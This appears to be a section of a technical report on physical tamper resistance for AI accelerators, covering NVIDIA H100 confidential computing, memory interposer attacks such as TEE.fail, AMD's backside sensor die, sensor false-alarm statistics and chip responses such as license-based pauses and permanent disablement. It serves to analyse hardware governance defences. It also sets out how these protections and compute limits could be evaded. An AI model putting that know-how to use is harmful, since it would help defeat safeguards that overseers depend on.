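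NVIDIA encrypts the links with AES-GCM, a standard method, using 256-bit keys. Each message uses a different starting value, so identical messages look different on the wire. Each also carries a tag that the receiver recalculates. If an attacker changes the message, the tags don't match and decryption fails. Both ends count the messages, so a recorded message doesn't work if an attacker sends it again. An attacker with an interposer can still deny service by causing errors and interrupting the work.

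In confidential mode the H100 disables JTAG, a port engineers use to test and debug chips. It also restricts the server's management controller to basic information about the card's health and turns off the performance counters, because their readings could reveal what a customer is computing. When the mode changes, the GPU resets and locks its memory until the firmware has erased the contents, so the next user can't recover leftover data.

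Many of these protections, including the special encryption and firewalls, are inactive when confidential mode is off, although the GPU still runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The host's operator can change the mode through the PCIe connection or the management controller. A cloud customer can detect the change by requesting an attestation report, and can withhold data until the report is correct. NVIDIA's design therefore protects a tenant from an operator. It would need further rules to stop an owner who runs his own models on his own chips from turning the protections off, since he has no customer who requires them.

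Nertney also writes that vendors' methods let buyers detect any meaningful modification made to the hardware during shipping. The methods he describes can expose a counterfeit chip or altered firmware. They can also detect some physical changes. NVIDIA warns, for example, that a legitimate repair to a Hopper GPU's memory can make older drivers reject its attestation report. But these methods would not detect a probe that leaves the report unchanged.

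### What Blackwell and Vera Rubin change

The August 2025 white paper repeats the 2023 lists of threats and still excludes sophisticated physical attacks from its scope. The main changes relevant to physical security concern the links between chips.

Hopper can combine eight GPUs for one customer in a mode called Protected PCIe. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that this mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption to improve performance. The 2023 paper named both NVLink and PCIe as connections that an attacker might record, but the corresponding passage in the 2025 paper mentions only PCIe.

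The gap could matter for large models. A model too big for one GPU is split across several, which exchange intermediate results, and sometimes parts of the model itself, over NVLink. An attacker who tapped those lines could collect this data without opening a chip package. The lines run at very high speed across a dense board, which probably makes them harder to tap than a PCIe slot. Blackwell's equivalent mode, which also covers up to eight GPUs, closes this gap.

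Blackwell also offers a faster way to encrypt PCIe traffic. On Hopper, software on the CPU encrypts the data and copies it into the shared staging area, and the GPU then fetches and decrypts it. Blackwell can instead encrypt data in the link hardware, using the industry standards TDISP and IDE. This avoids the extra copying, but the CPU has to support the same standards, and any switch between the CPU and GPU has to pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe the method partly as a future option. It reduces the overhead of protecting against interposers, but it adds no protection against someone who opens the chip.

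Vera Rubin, the platform after Blackwell, combines a CPU called Vera with a GPU called Rubin. The *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2026), a public record of the platform's security testing on the certification-tracking site sec-certs, shows that a "Vera PSC Cryptographic Module" entered the queue for FIPS 140-3 validation on August 21, 2026 and moved into review on September 16. NVIDIA defines the PSC, or Platform Security Controller, as an embedded security engine in some of its devices. The entry doesn't show that the Rubin GPU has any new physical protection.

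### What the H100's certificate establishes

The H100 has a Level 2 FIPS 140-3 certificate, number 5446. Corsec, a consultancy that worked with NVIDIA on the validation, announced it in *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*. The announcement gives no details of the GPU's physical protections and refers readers to the module's security policy on NIST's website. Manufacturers must state in that policy which components the certificate covers and how those components are physically protected.

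An ordinary opaque chip package might meet much of what Level 2 requires, so the certificate is weak evidence of a special coating. A module's overall level is the lowest it reaches in any of the standard's areas, so the H100's physical protection could have earned a higher rating than Level 2, but the overall level alone is no reason to think it did.

Several questions that matter to an AI developer or a regulator remain open after a Level 2 result:

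- Level 2 doesn't require the module to respond to an intrusion or to abnormal voltage and temperature.
- The certificate covers a defined cryptographic module, and the level alone doesn't reveal whether the HBM and the power circuitry fall inside it.
- A server's cooling hardware normally covers the accelerator's package, so an inspector might have to take the machine apart to see a scratch.

Unlike the Level 4 certificate of IBM's 4758 coprocessor, a Level 2 certificate gives no reason to think that an H100 would detect someone drilling into it.

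### Attacks on the memory beside the GPU

In 2025, several academic groups showed that an attacker with physical access could defeat confidential computing without opening a processor or a GPU. They placed inexpensive interposers on the memory connections of servers with Intel and AMD processors. In October, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix described one of these attacks, TEE.fail, which works on current DDR5 memory and uses equipment that costs less than $1,000. The attacker also needs administrative control of the machine, which a data center's operator already has.

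The researchers recovered secret keys that Intel systems use to sign attestation reports. An operator with such a key can forge evidence that a customer's work is running inside a protected virtual machine. They showed that forged reports could also undermine NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, so a customer might believe a model was running under protection when it wasn't. Intel and AMD replied that such physical attacks fall outside their threat models.

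The GPU is exposed to this attack because it depends on the CPU. Gu and colleagues explain that the confidential virtual machine on the CPU holds all the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full authority to configure the GPU. Anyone who compromises the virtual machine has effectively compromised the GPU's protection. Gu and colleagues cite eight works on security flaws in AMD's version of these virtual machines and four on flaws in Intel's. Vendors deliver some fixes as firmware updates, but these help much less when the weakness lies in how the hardware encrypts its memory.

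The 2025 attacks also conflict with NVIDIA's list of goals. Nertney and Mandakolathur repeated in August 2025 that interposers on DDR memory should not be able to leak data or code. NVIDIA relies on Intel and AMD for that protection, but neither company promises to stop such an attacker. A customer who reads only NVIDIA's documents could reasonably conclude that the complete system resists this kind of attack.

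A perfect mesh around the GPU would not have stopped these attacks, because the interposer is on a different component. The GPU can keep working normally while the attacker collects the keys.

### AMD's protection for the back of the chip

AMD has disclosed a kind of physical sensor that is missing from NVIDIA's white papers, but for a different type of chip. AMD's data-center GPUs belong to its Instinct line, while its new tamper-resistant devices belong to Versal, a line of adaptive chips that combine ordinary processors with programmable logic, circuitry that customers can configure after manufacture. Chips that consist mainly of this logic are called field-programmable gate arrays, or FPGAs. Customers configure an FPGA by loading a file called a bitstream, which is usually encrypted because it often contains valuable designs.

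In two bulletins from 2026, AMD told owners of its older 7-Series FPGAs that the chips were not designed to resist attacks through the back of the silicon. The first, *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus*, appeared in February, after academic researchers had shown that an attacker could use optical measurements to recover configuration data that was supposed to be encrypted. AMD advised owners to keep systems closed except for maintenance and repairs by authorized staff.

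AMD's September bulletin, *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port (ICAP)* (2026), numbered AMD-SB-8034, concerns a related attack that the researcher Antonio Saavedra demonstrated on an Artix-7 FPGA. Some customers decrypt part of a bitstream inside the programmable logic and then send it through an internal port to reconfigure the chip while it runs. An attacker with unrestricted access to the back of the die and the specialized equipment that laboratories use to investigate failed chips could read the decrypted data as it crossed that port, without breaking the encryption.

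AMD believes that other 7-Series and Zynq-7000 chips used in the same way share the weakness. It says this kind of access is outside the threat model and tells customers to assume that the encryption can't protect a chip in an attacker's physical possession. AMD leaves physical protection to the company that builds the finished product, and where the risk of attack is higher, it suggests enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering, and coatings or potting that make the die harder to reach.

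Two months later, on November 12, 2026, AMD announced its Versal TR devices, which build some of that protection into the chip itself. They extend the Versal AI Edge Series Gen 2, and TechPowerUp reprinted the press release as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) reports that AMD bonds a second die containing sensors over the entire back of the main die. The device won't start if someone has removed or tampered with the second die. According to AMD, these are the first FPGA-based or adaptive chips with built-in protection against attacks from the back.

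The design protects the back of the chip, which a mesh on the front leaves exposed, by making an attacker first get past a layer containing working circuits. Refusing to start also counters an attacker who removes the layer while the power is off. AMD is selling the devices for defense, critical infrastructure, data-center networking and financial technology. Many customers in these markets currently combine enclosures and board-level protections themselves, which adds cost and complexity.

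A protective die could suit an AI accelerator better than resin, because silicon conducts heat about 600 times as well as ordinary epoxy. Take the same 1,200-watt chip and 16 square centimeters of area that gave an impossible 3,750 °C for a millimeter of epoxy. With a silicon layer 0.8 millimeters thick and a conductivity of about 120 watts per meter per degree, the temperature difference is:

ΔT = 1,200 × 0.0008 / (120 × 0.0016) = 5 °C

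The bond between the two dies would add to this, and the heat from the accelerator might interfere with the sensors. Even so, the estimate suggests that heat alone doesn't rule out active protection on the back of a powerful chip. Coverage would be a harder problem, because an accelerator has memory stacks and dense wiring beside its compute die, and a layer bonded only to the compute die would leave them exposed.

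At the Hot Chips conference in 2026, AMD presented another adaptive chip, the Versal Premium Gen 2. ServeTheHome reports that the memory in its package is always encrypted, so a probe on the memory wiring would not directly expose the data. NVIDIA's H100 does not encrypt its HBM, the memory inside its package. The comparison is not entirely fair to NVIDIA, because an AI accelerator moves far more data to and from memory than an adaptive chip does.

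The two companies' disclosures also assume different attackers. AMD's *design security* page describes anti-tamper technology as a way to protect the designs in customers' products from cloning and reverse engineering. The customer wants the protection to work, and so has good reason to install it correctly, choose a suitable enclosure and report faults. An AI company that wants to evade a limit on its own chips has the opposite incentives.

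## Tamper sensors and false alarms

A tamper sensor measures a physical quantity, such as voltage, temperature or light, and a circuit raises an alarm when the reading leaves an expected range. An active mesh works the same way, using resistance or capacitance. Tampering changes these readings, but so do a heavy processor load, a broken cooling pump and a cold delivery van. The designer has to choose a range that includes the readings expected during normal shipping and data center use but excludes those caused by an attack.

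### What each sensor measures

| Sensor | What it measures | Tampering it can reveal | Ordinary events that look similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage | The level of the power supply | A brief disturbance meant to cause an error | A sudden change in workload; a failing power supply |
| Clock | Missing or irregular ticks of the timing signal | Attempts to stop the chip or make it mistime a step | A power fault that upsets the clock circuit |
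| Temperature | The heat of the chip or board, and how fast it changes | Chilling memory to preserve keys; heating a chip to cause errors | A failed fan or pump; a job starting; winter transport |
| Light | Light inside the enclosure or on the silicon | An opened case; a laser | A technician opening the lid for a repair |
| Radiation | X-rays and other ionizing radiation | X-ray imaging; attempts to fix data in memory | Cargo screening |
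| Radio response | How radio waves travel inside a metal case | An inserted probe; an opened lid; a moved part | Fans, heat, a replaced cable |

Petrie and Aarne suggest most of these sensors for an enclosure around an AI accelerator. They list rare false positives among their design goals but don't say how rare they should be.

Light and radiation sensors can probably distinguish an attack from normal conditions most easily, because a sealed enclosure is normally dark and natural radiation is weak. Their false alarms are more likely to come from legitimate work, such as a technician opening a lid or a customs officer X-raying a crate. Anderson explains in *Tamper Resistance* that a designer might want a radiation sensor because ionizing radiation can burn data into memory, which could leave a trace of the keys after the chip has erased them.

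Voltage, clock speed and temperature are harder to judge because they can change in ordinary use. *NonSense* (Cetin, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways of measuring them on FPGAs. A converter can turn a voltage or temperature directly into a number, or the chip can time a small test circuit and infer the conditions from its speed. One such circuit, a ring oscillator, sends a signal around a loop of logic gates, and the chip counts the laps. Another, a time-to-digital converter, sends a signal down a line of delay elements and records how far it gets in a fixed time. Voltage, temperature and age all affect the speed of both circuits, so any of them could cause a slow reading.

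Clock monitors check for missing ticks, long pauses or a wrong frequency. Some designs rely on the lock signal of a phase-locked loop, the circuit that keeps a clock steady. Cetin and colleagues caution designers not to expect this signal to catch every clock disturbance, because it covers only the loop's own circuitry.

### Power swings during training

AI training is a difficult environment for a voltage sensor. The accelerators in a large job alternate between computing and exchanging results. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for training racks, reports that an H100's power draw falls almost instantly by about 80% when the exchange begins, or about 560 watts for a 700-watt chip. Power draw falls this way on every accelerator in the job within milliseconds of the others.

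A voltage regulator can't adjust instantly, so the voltage overshoots when the load disappears and sags when it returns. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), these swings can build up in less than a millisecond and reach the low-voltage lines that feed the GPU's core. Recent Open Compute Project specifications for AI racks allow the rack's supply voltage to deviate by up to about 3% in tests with sudden load changes, so a tamper alarm on that supply has to tolerate swings of that size. A voltage attack is also a short sag or spike, and the designer can only distinguish it from a load change by its size, duration or shape.

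According to the same review, the swings can be too fast for a server's monitoring equipment to record. An operator who investigates a voltage alarm may find nothing in the logs to explain it, whether or not anyone tampered with the machine.

Operators can make the load steadier. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that fills the pauses with extra work, which removed the training pulses from the power draw of a region-scale cluster. The software was meant to protect the electrical grid and the power equipment, but a steadier load should also cause fewer voltage alarms. The extra work does use more electricity.

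### Heat, age and shipping

Anderson considers temperature the worst source of trouble for tamper alarms, ahead of vibration, power transients and electromagnetic interference. Designers want an alarm for extreme cold because chilled memory keeps its contents after the power goes off. But an aircraft hold can get as cold as −40 °C, so a module that destroys itself when frozen can't travel reliably as ordinary freight. Anderson's team bought cryptographic modules on eBay and found that they no longer worked when they arrived. Temperature alarms are even harder to use in military equipment, which must be rated from −55 to +155 °C.

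An accelerator also produces a lot of heat, and its temperature can jump when a job starts or a coolant pump fails. One remedy is to ignore slow changes and react only to fast ones. *Design-Agnostic Distributed Timing Fault Injection Monitor With End-to-End Design Automation* (2025) reports tests of an on-chip monitor that adjusts itself as conditions change. The monitor detected sudden cooling and heating but gave no false alert when a temperature chamber simulated a normal change in the surroundings. This method depends on choosing the right acceptance window, the range of readings that the monitor treats as normal. An accelerator starting a job may heat up much faster than a room does, so a window that suits a small chip on a test bench could be too narrow for an accelerator.

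Temperature can affect sensors on the same chip differently, which makes their readings hard to correct. Cetin and colleagues placed 79 time-to-digital converters across one FPGA, calibrated them at room temperature, and then varied the temperature from 0 to 80 °C. Some of the circuits sped up as they warmed, rather than slowing down as engineers might expect. At 80 °C, readings from different parts of the chip had shifted in opposite directions, so a single correction for the whole chip would have made some of them worse.

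The same researchers measured the effect of age. They kept an FPGA at 85 °C for 535 hours with its core voltage 20% above normal, which speeds up wear, and let it cool to 25 °C before each set of readings:

- **Ring oscillator:** Its frequency fell by 2.6%, from about 202 to 197 megahertz.
- **Time-to-digital converter:** Its reading fell by 44%, from 58.0 to 32.4 delay elements. About 78% of this change came in the first 100 hours.
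- **Built-in temperature sensor:** Its reading rose from 30.5 to 36.5 °C in the first 14 hours. From 36 hours onwards it returned only an invalid code that corresponds to −273.15 °C.

If the alarm threshold for the time-to-digital converter hadn't been changed since the chip was new, the converter could have given a false alarm. The broken temperature sensor raised no alarm, perhaps because a high-temperature alarm doesn't respond to an impossibly low reading. A low-temperature alarm would have gone off continuously if the reading hadn't been rejected as invalid. Cetin and colleagues couldn't determine why the sensor failed, or whether the earlier rise in its readings came from the sensor or from the chip running warmer. They also stressed one small FPGA well beyond its normal conditions, so the percentages can't be used to predict how an accelerator would age. But the experiment shows that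 two sensors on one chip can age at very different rates.

### A fan inside the case

The best public measurements of false alarms in a working computer come from radio sensing. In *Anti-Tamper Radio*, Staat, Tobisch and colleagues (2021) put a transmitting antenna and a receiving antenna inside the metal case of a rack server. The waves bounce off everything in the case, so a new object changes the received signal. A monitor compares each measurement with a reference from the intact machine. Each measurement covers 500 frequencies and takes about a quarter of a second.

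Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues (2025), in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection*, break such a measurement into four parts:

measurement = reference + ordinary change + effect of tampering + random noise

The monitor has the reference and the total, but it cannot directly separate the other three parts. The same is true of a voltage or temperature sensor.

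Staat and colleagues ran their server for ten days, switching the processor between idle and full load about every three hours, while a robot repeatedly lowered a needle 1 millimeter thick through holes in the lid. The radio readings rose and fell with the processor's load. They used a short training period to find and discard the 30% of frequencies that varied most in normal use. They then set the threshold just high enough that no normal reading exceeded it. With laboratory equipment, the system detected the needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. With radio chips that cost less than $5 each, it detected the needle at 90 to 108.

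These detection rates are good, but ten days is a short test of false alarms. When an event doesn't occur during a trial, statisticians commonly take three events per trial as the highest plausible rate. Ten days without a false alarm on one server are therefore compatible with more than 100 false alarms a year. Showing that a device has at most a 0.1% chance of a false alarm each year would take about 3,000 device-years without one. The researchers also chose the threshold from the same readings that they used to count false alarms, so the test was easier than real use. They didn't test the effects of aging or of the cold, humidity and shocks of shipping.

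Shaygan Tabar and colleagues measured how much damage a single fan can do. They worked with a desktop computer, a thinner needle and a much narrower band of radio frequencies. "Missed" in the table is the share of needle insertions that the system failed to detect:

| Setup | False alarms | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fan off | 0% | 24% |
| Fan on, same threshold | 83% | 7% |
| Fan on, threshold raised to stop false alarms | 0% | 77% |
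| Fan on, same threshold, reflector tuned to cancel the fan | 2.4% | 20% |
| Fan on, reflector tuned, threshold reset | 0% | 23% |

The reflector is a panel of 64 elements that changes how the waves bounce around the case. The researchers chose its settings while the fan was running, to minimize the fan's effect on the received signal. This made the sensor less sensitive to the fan but left it almost as sensitive to the needle. Even at the 2.4% rate, the sensor would be unusable unless the threshold were reset, because the percentages apply to individual readings. At one reading a second, it would give about 2,000 false alarms a day.

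### Environmental failure protection

FIPS 140-3 deals with abnormal temperature and voltage in two ways. With environmental failure protection (EFP), the module has sensors and responds when conditions leave its normal range. With environmental failure testing (EFT), a laboratory takes the module to extremes and checks that its secrets stay safe. A module that relies on testing alone doesn't need an environmental alarm, so it can avoid false alarms by not having one. Level 3 accepts either method, but Level 4 requires EFP, according to atsec's *FIPS 140 3 vs 140 2* (2024). NIST is still adding guidance, and its *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* (2026) lists a new item on environmental testing dated November 20, 2026.

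The nShield 5s, a security module from the company Entrust, shows what such limits look like in a product. It is a circuit board that plugs into a server's PCIe slot, with its components under hard, opaque epoxy, and it meets Level 3. Entrust's *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module FIPS 140-3 Non-Proprietary Security Policy* (2026) gives four limits, all of which use EFP:

| Condition | Limit | Response |
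|---|---|---|
| Low temperature | 2 °C | Shutdown |
| High temperature | 95 °C | Shutdown |
| Low voltage | 8 V | Shutdown |
| High voltage | 14.5 V | Shutdown |

The policy doesn't specify which supply the voltage limits apply to. If it is the 12-volt line common on PCIe cards, the module tolerates a drop of a third and a rise of about a fifth. Ordinary load changes would be unlikely to cross these limits, which are far wider than the 3% swings that a training rack has to tolerate. However, wide limits on the incoming supply would also miss a small, brief disturbance closer to the chip, where the circuits run at a much lower voltage.

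Entrust ships the module by ordinary carrier, and a delivery van can easily get colder than 2 °C in winter. A temperature limit that only causes a shutdown shouldn't harm a module that is already off. The same limit would cause much more trouble if the module monitored temperature on battery power and erased its keys when it got too cold. Entrust asks customers to inspect the module on arrival and monthly after that, so the epoxy provides evidence of attacks that don't affect voltage or temperature.

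The module's limits would not suit an accelerator, which runs hotter and has sharper changes in power draw. A manufacturer would need to measure the accelerator's own normal range, including its behavior when a fan or pump fails.

### Where to set the threshold

An alarm threshold close to the normal reading catches weak attacks but gives more false alarms. In *Writing a Good Security Paper for ISSCC (2025)*, ten chip-security specialists who review papers for a leading circuits conference warn that frequent false positives "lead to a reliability problem" (Banerjee, Juvekar and colleagues, 2025). They ask researchers to consider attackers who set off the alarm on purpose, and to show that a sensor catches the attacks hardest for it to detect, since an attacker who knows the design will choose those.

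A simple calculation shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Suppose a sensor takes 1,000 readings a second, or about 31.6 billion a year. Its noise follows a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, and each reading is independent of the others. The alarm is one-sided, meaning that it goes off only when a reading is too high. The threshold is a number of standard deviations above the average, where one standard deviation is the typical size of the noise. Then:

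false alarms per year = 31.6 billion × probability that the noise exceeds the threshold

At 7 standard deviations, that probability is about 1.3 in a trillion, which gives 0.04 false alarms per device each year. Now suppose an attack raises the reading by 7.5 standard deviations. The noise adds to this or subtracts from it, so the sensor catches the attack only some of the time:

| Threshold (standard deviations) | False alarms per device per year | False alarms per year in 100,000 devices | Chance that one reading catches the attack |
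|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 31 | 3.1 million | 93% |
| 7 | 0.04 | 4,000 | 69% |
| 7.5 | 0.001 | 100 | 50% |
| 8 | 0.00002 | 2 | 31% |

With an alarm threshold of 7 standard deviations, a single accelerator would have a false alarm about once in 25 years, but an operator with 100,000 accelerators would have about 11 a day.

In the table, raising the threshold from 7 to 8 cuts false alarms by a factor of about 2,000 and the chance of catching the attack on each reading by a little over half. If the attack lasts for ten readings, a sensor set to 8 still has a 97% chance of catching it at least once. The higher threshold is much worse at detecting weaker attacks. If an attack shifts the reading by 5 standard deviations, the chance of detection per reading falls from 2.3% at a threshold of 7 to 0.13% at 8.

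Very short attacks are also hard to detect, because a sensor that takes an instantaneous reading once per millisecond will usually miss a disturbance that lasts a microsecond. Taking a million readings a second would solve this, but noise would then cross the threshold a thousand times as often. With the threshold at 8 standard deviations, the 100,000 devices would have about 2,000 false alarms a year instead of 2.

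### Why real noise is worse

Sensor errors in real equipment often have heavy tails, which means that extreme readings are much more common than a bell curve predicts. Suppose that one reading in a billion comes from an electrical spike large enough to cross any practical threshold. Each device would then have about 32 false alarms a year from spikes alone, and raising the threshold from 7 to 8 standard deviations would not reduce that number. An engineer who watched the sensor for a whole day would have less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing such a spike.

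Aging and temperature can both cause drift, a slow change in a sensor's average reading. If the average moves one standard deviation toward a threshold set at 7, the margin shrinks to 6, and false alarms rise from 0.04 to 31 per device each year. If it moves one standard deviation away from the threshold, the chance of catching the example attack falls from 69% to 31%. A designer can update the reference to follow the drift, but the sensor may then also adapt to an attacker who changes the conditions slowly. Staat and colleagues suggest renewing their radio reference gradually, but say this needs more study for the same reason.

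The calculation also assumes that false alarms on different devices are independent. In a training cluster, a shared cause can affect thousands of sensors at once, because the accelerators change their power draw together and many share power and cooling equipment. A cluster might go months without a false alarm and then have thousands in one second. If each alarm only pauses a chip, this could be less disruptive than the same number of alarms spread over the year, since a large job might stop once rather than thousands of times. But if each alarm permanently disables a chip, the operator could lose a large part of the cluster at once. Shared causes also make it less effective to require several sensors on a chip to trigger before raising an alarm, because one voltage sag may trigger all of them.

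### How many alarms are real

Suppose each of 100,000 devices has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year, as in the example with a threshold of 7.5. The operator can expect 100 false alarms. If there is also one real attack that year and the sensor detects it, there are 101 alarms in total:

probability that an alarm is real = 1 / (1 + 100) ≈ 1%

Because of the base-rate problem, even an accurate sensor produces mostly false alarms when attacks are very rare. The operator gets an alarm about every three and a half days, and a security team that has found nothing behind the first fifty may check the next one less carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.001% per year, or one false alarm per 100,000 devices each year.

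The result depends heavily on the number of attacks. If a thief opens one device to steal model weights, the alarm he causes is hard to tell from the false ones. But if a company tampers with 1,000 chips to escape a limit on computing power, and the sensors detect half, there are 500 real alarms alongside about 100 false ones. The number of false alarms would normally vary by only about 10 from year to year by chance, so an inspector would notice the increase without investigating any single alarm. This works only if the alarms reach someone other than the company, and if no shared power or cooling fault has also caused hundreds of alarms.

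A 1% chance of an attack may justify sending a technician to look at the device, or pausing it for an hour, if the secrets inside are valuable enough. Destroying an expensive accelerator on the same evidence is much harder to justify, because the operator would destroy, on average, 99 healthy ones for each one under attack.

### When a repair fails the check

NVIDIA has had a related problem with attestation, although the chips failed an integrity check and no tamper sensor was involved.

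A repair to HBM3, the memory on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, can make attestation fail. When diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, the repair permanently turns it off by setting fuses, so the GPU works normally and the customer doesn't have to return it. But the repair also changes measurements that attestation checks. NVIDIA warns in an advisory that drivers older than r550.127.05 don't recognize the change as legitimate, so attestation fails with a measurement mismatch error. NVIDIA lists five affected driver versions and says the failures are not a security vulnerability.

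Unlike a false alarm from a noisy sensor, this mismatch comes from a permanent change to the chip, so repeating the check with the same driver or loosening the threshold wouldn't help. The software has to account for the repair, as NVIDIA's newer driver does. A customer could lose access to a confidential service until the upgrade, but the GPU itself was unharmed. If the chip had been designed to destroy itself after a failed check, a repair feature meant to make the hardware more reliable would have led to the destruction of working GPUs.

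A known false alarm can also complicate an investigation. NVIDIA tells customers who see the error before upgrading to refer their security teams to the advisory, so they can confirm that the known hardware change caused it. An unauthorized configuration change could also produce mismatched measurements, and a busy team might wrongly blame a memory repair. Upgrading the driver first makes that mistake less likely, because a memory repair then no longer causes the error.

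## What a chip does when it detects tampering

The cost of a false alarm depends on how the chip responds. These are the main responses, from the easiest to undo to the hardest:

| Response | What it protects | How fast it must act | What recovery takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | Evidence of the event | Before the intruder can cut the power or alter the log | Nothing |
| Alert to staff | Whatever staff can still save | Minutes, while the intruder is still there | A check by a technician |
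| Reset | Data in working memory | Milliseconds | Restarting the job from its last saved state |
| Pause until re-authorized | The chip, against unauthorized use | Before the attacker can get useful work from it | A new license, or a command from a trusted officer |
| Erasing session keys | A customer's current data | Milliseconds | A new attestation report and new keys |
| Loss of the identity key | The chip's signature, against forgery | Milliseconds | A new key from the manufacturer if the design allows it, otherwise a new chip |
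| Permanent disablement | Limits on the chip's future use | Before the attacker can disconnect the mechanism | A new chip |

Some commercial security modules already match the response to the cause. Thales' *Security in Operation*, a guide to the company's Luna 7 modules, describes three levels of response. A slightly abnormal temperature or voltage produces a warning that clears itself when the reading returns to normal. A larger deviation, an opened chassis or a removed card halts the module until a security officer clears the alarm. Customers can choose a setting that deletes the module's contents after any of the more serious events, but Thales leaves it off by default.

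### Warnings and resets

A tamper event on a Luna module resets the circuit that connects it to its host computer, so the module can't report the cause until someone reboots it. The ordinary status commands then show only the latest event, and an administrator has to run a separate diagnostic tool to find out whether there were others.

An intruder can block a chip's tamper alert by unplugging the network cable. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that staff can investigate any accelerator that misses one. Staff would also notice if someone had switched off or stolen a chip. However, any network fault that interrupts the signal would look like a possible attack.

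A reset interrupts whatever the accelerator was doing, but large training jobs already cope with frequent interruptions. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, almost nine times a day. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A job like this restarts from saved copies of the model, so an occasional false alarm that only reset a chip would add little disruption. However, a reset doesn't stop an attacker who is still there when the chip restarts.

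### Pausing until someone gives permission

A pause keeps the chip out of use until a trusted person or organization has decided that it is safe. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building this into the accelerator's own circuits. Thousands of small security blocks would sit throughout the die. Each would control a simple operation that the chip can't work without, such as addition or the routing of data. A block works in four steps:

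1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero, so the operation it controls is switched off.
2. The block generates a random number, and the chip's owner passes it to an authorizer, such as a regulator.
3. The authorizer returns a signed license for that number. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance. An old license won't work, because it contains a different number.
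4. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block switches the operation off until another license arrives.

Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100's die. He suggests that the blocks could include detectors that reset the allowance to zero when they sense a voltage or laser attack. After a false alarm, the owner would lose only the time it takes to get a new license.

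Petrie warns that an attacker who destroyed every copy of the authorizer's signing keys would make the pause permanent for all the chips, because nobody could issue new licenses. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places. He also suggests licenses that last for days, so that a data center can keep working through a network failure.

### Erasing keys

Designers prefer to erase keys rather than data because keys are much smaller, and encrypted data is unreadable without its key. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of HBM and can write about 3 terabytes per second, so overwriting all of it takes at least 27 milliseconds. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so a chip can overwrite it almost instantly.

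Erasing keys protects only encrypted data. The H100 encrypts its links but not its HBM, so erasing the session keys would protect recorded traffic but leave the model and the customer's data readable in memory. To protect those, the chip would also have to overwrite the memory or cut power to it. HBM loses its contents without power, usually within seconds, but cold slows the loss.

Copies of the secrets may also exist outside the protected chip. Thales' *HSM Tamper Behavior* describes an appliance that restarts if it can't reach its security module for five minutes, to clear any sensitive information it has cached. A five-minute delay may be short enough to stop someone who has to carry the machine away, but an attacker who already has access to the appliance's memory could copy a key long before then.

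Session keys are easy to replace because they are temporary. The customer requests a new attestation report, agrees on new keys and sends the data again. Long-lived keys are harder to replace. For nShield modules, Entrust's *Physical security of the HSM* requires several administrators to present their smart cards before a module gets its keys back and rejoins the network. The procedure is slow, but it prevents one dishonest administrator from restoring the keys of a module that someone has opened.

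Losing its identity key can permanently disable a device. IBM (2021) warns about this in the installation manual for its 4769 coprocessor, a successor to the 4758. Each card leaves the factory with a certified device key, which proves that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with it. If "tampering or accident" triggers any of the sensors, the card erases the key and can never work again, even if the alarm was false. NIST's *Certificate #4079* records that the card met Level 4 of the previous version of the FIPS standard, which makes its enclosure one of the strongest certified ones available.

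### Why a chip can work without its keys

Erasing the device key disables the IBM card only because IBM designed the card to need the key. An AI accelerator's arithmetic circuits don't need an identity key to multiply numbers. If the key is erased, remote customers can't verify that the accelerator is genuine, but an owner who runs his own models has no remote customers. A thief could also use the chip or sell it to someone who doesn't care about attestation.

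To prevent this, the designer has to make something essential depend on the erased secret. O'Gara and colleagues suggest two candidates, a key that the accelerator needs to start up and the calibration constants for its input and output circuits, which are settings that let the chip exchange data reliably.

A start-up key that decrypts firmware has the same weakness described earlier for PUF enclosures, because one leaked copy of the firmware could revive every chip. Calibration constants may be better if they differ from chip to chip, since constants copied from one accelerator might not work in another. But Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker who obtained the manufacturer's tuning procedure could restore the constants. A state with thousands of confiscated or diverted chips would have good reason to pay for such a leak.

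Permanently disabling the chip would close this gap, and the flexHEG proposal includes this as an optional second response. Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

### Disabling the hardware

Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to disable an accelerator permanently:

| Method | How it works | Can it be added to an existing accelerator? |
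|---|---|---|
| Stored charge | Capacitors charge up during normal operation. After an alarm, they send a damaging surge of voltage through critical components. | Yes, because it doesn't require changes to the main die |
| Antifuses | Thousands or millions of tiny open connections throughout the die close permanently, and the chip can't work with them closed. | No, because the chip's designer has to build them in |
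| Reactive material | A thin layer on the chip's surface produces intense heat and destroys critical parts. | Probably, but the method is experimental |

Antifuses are the hardest to repair because an attacker would have to reopen a very large number of connections throughout the chip without harming the circuits around them. However, closing an antifuse requires a high voltage, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to disable an external source of that voltage first. The chip therefore has to start responding before anyone can reach the power circuit.

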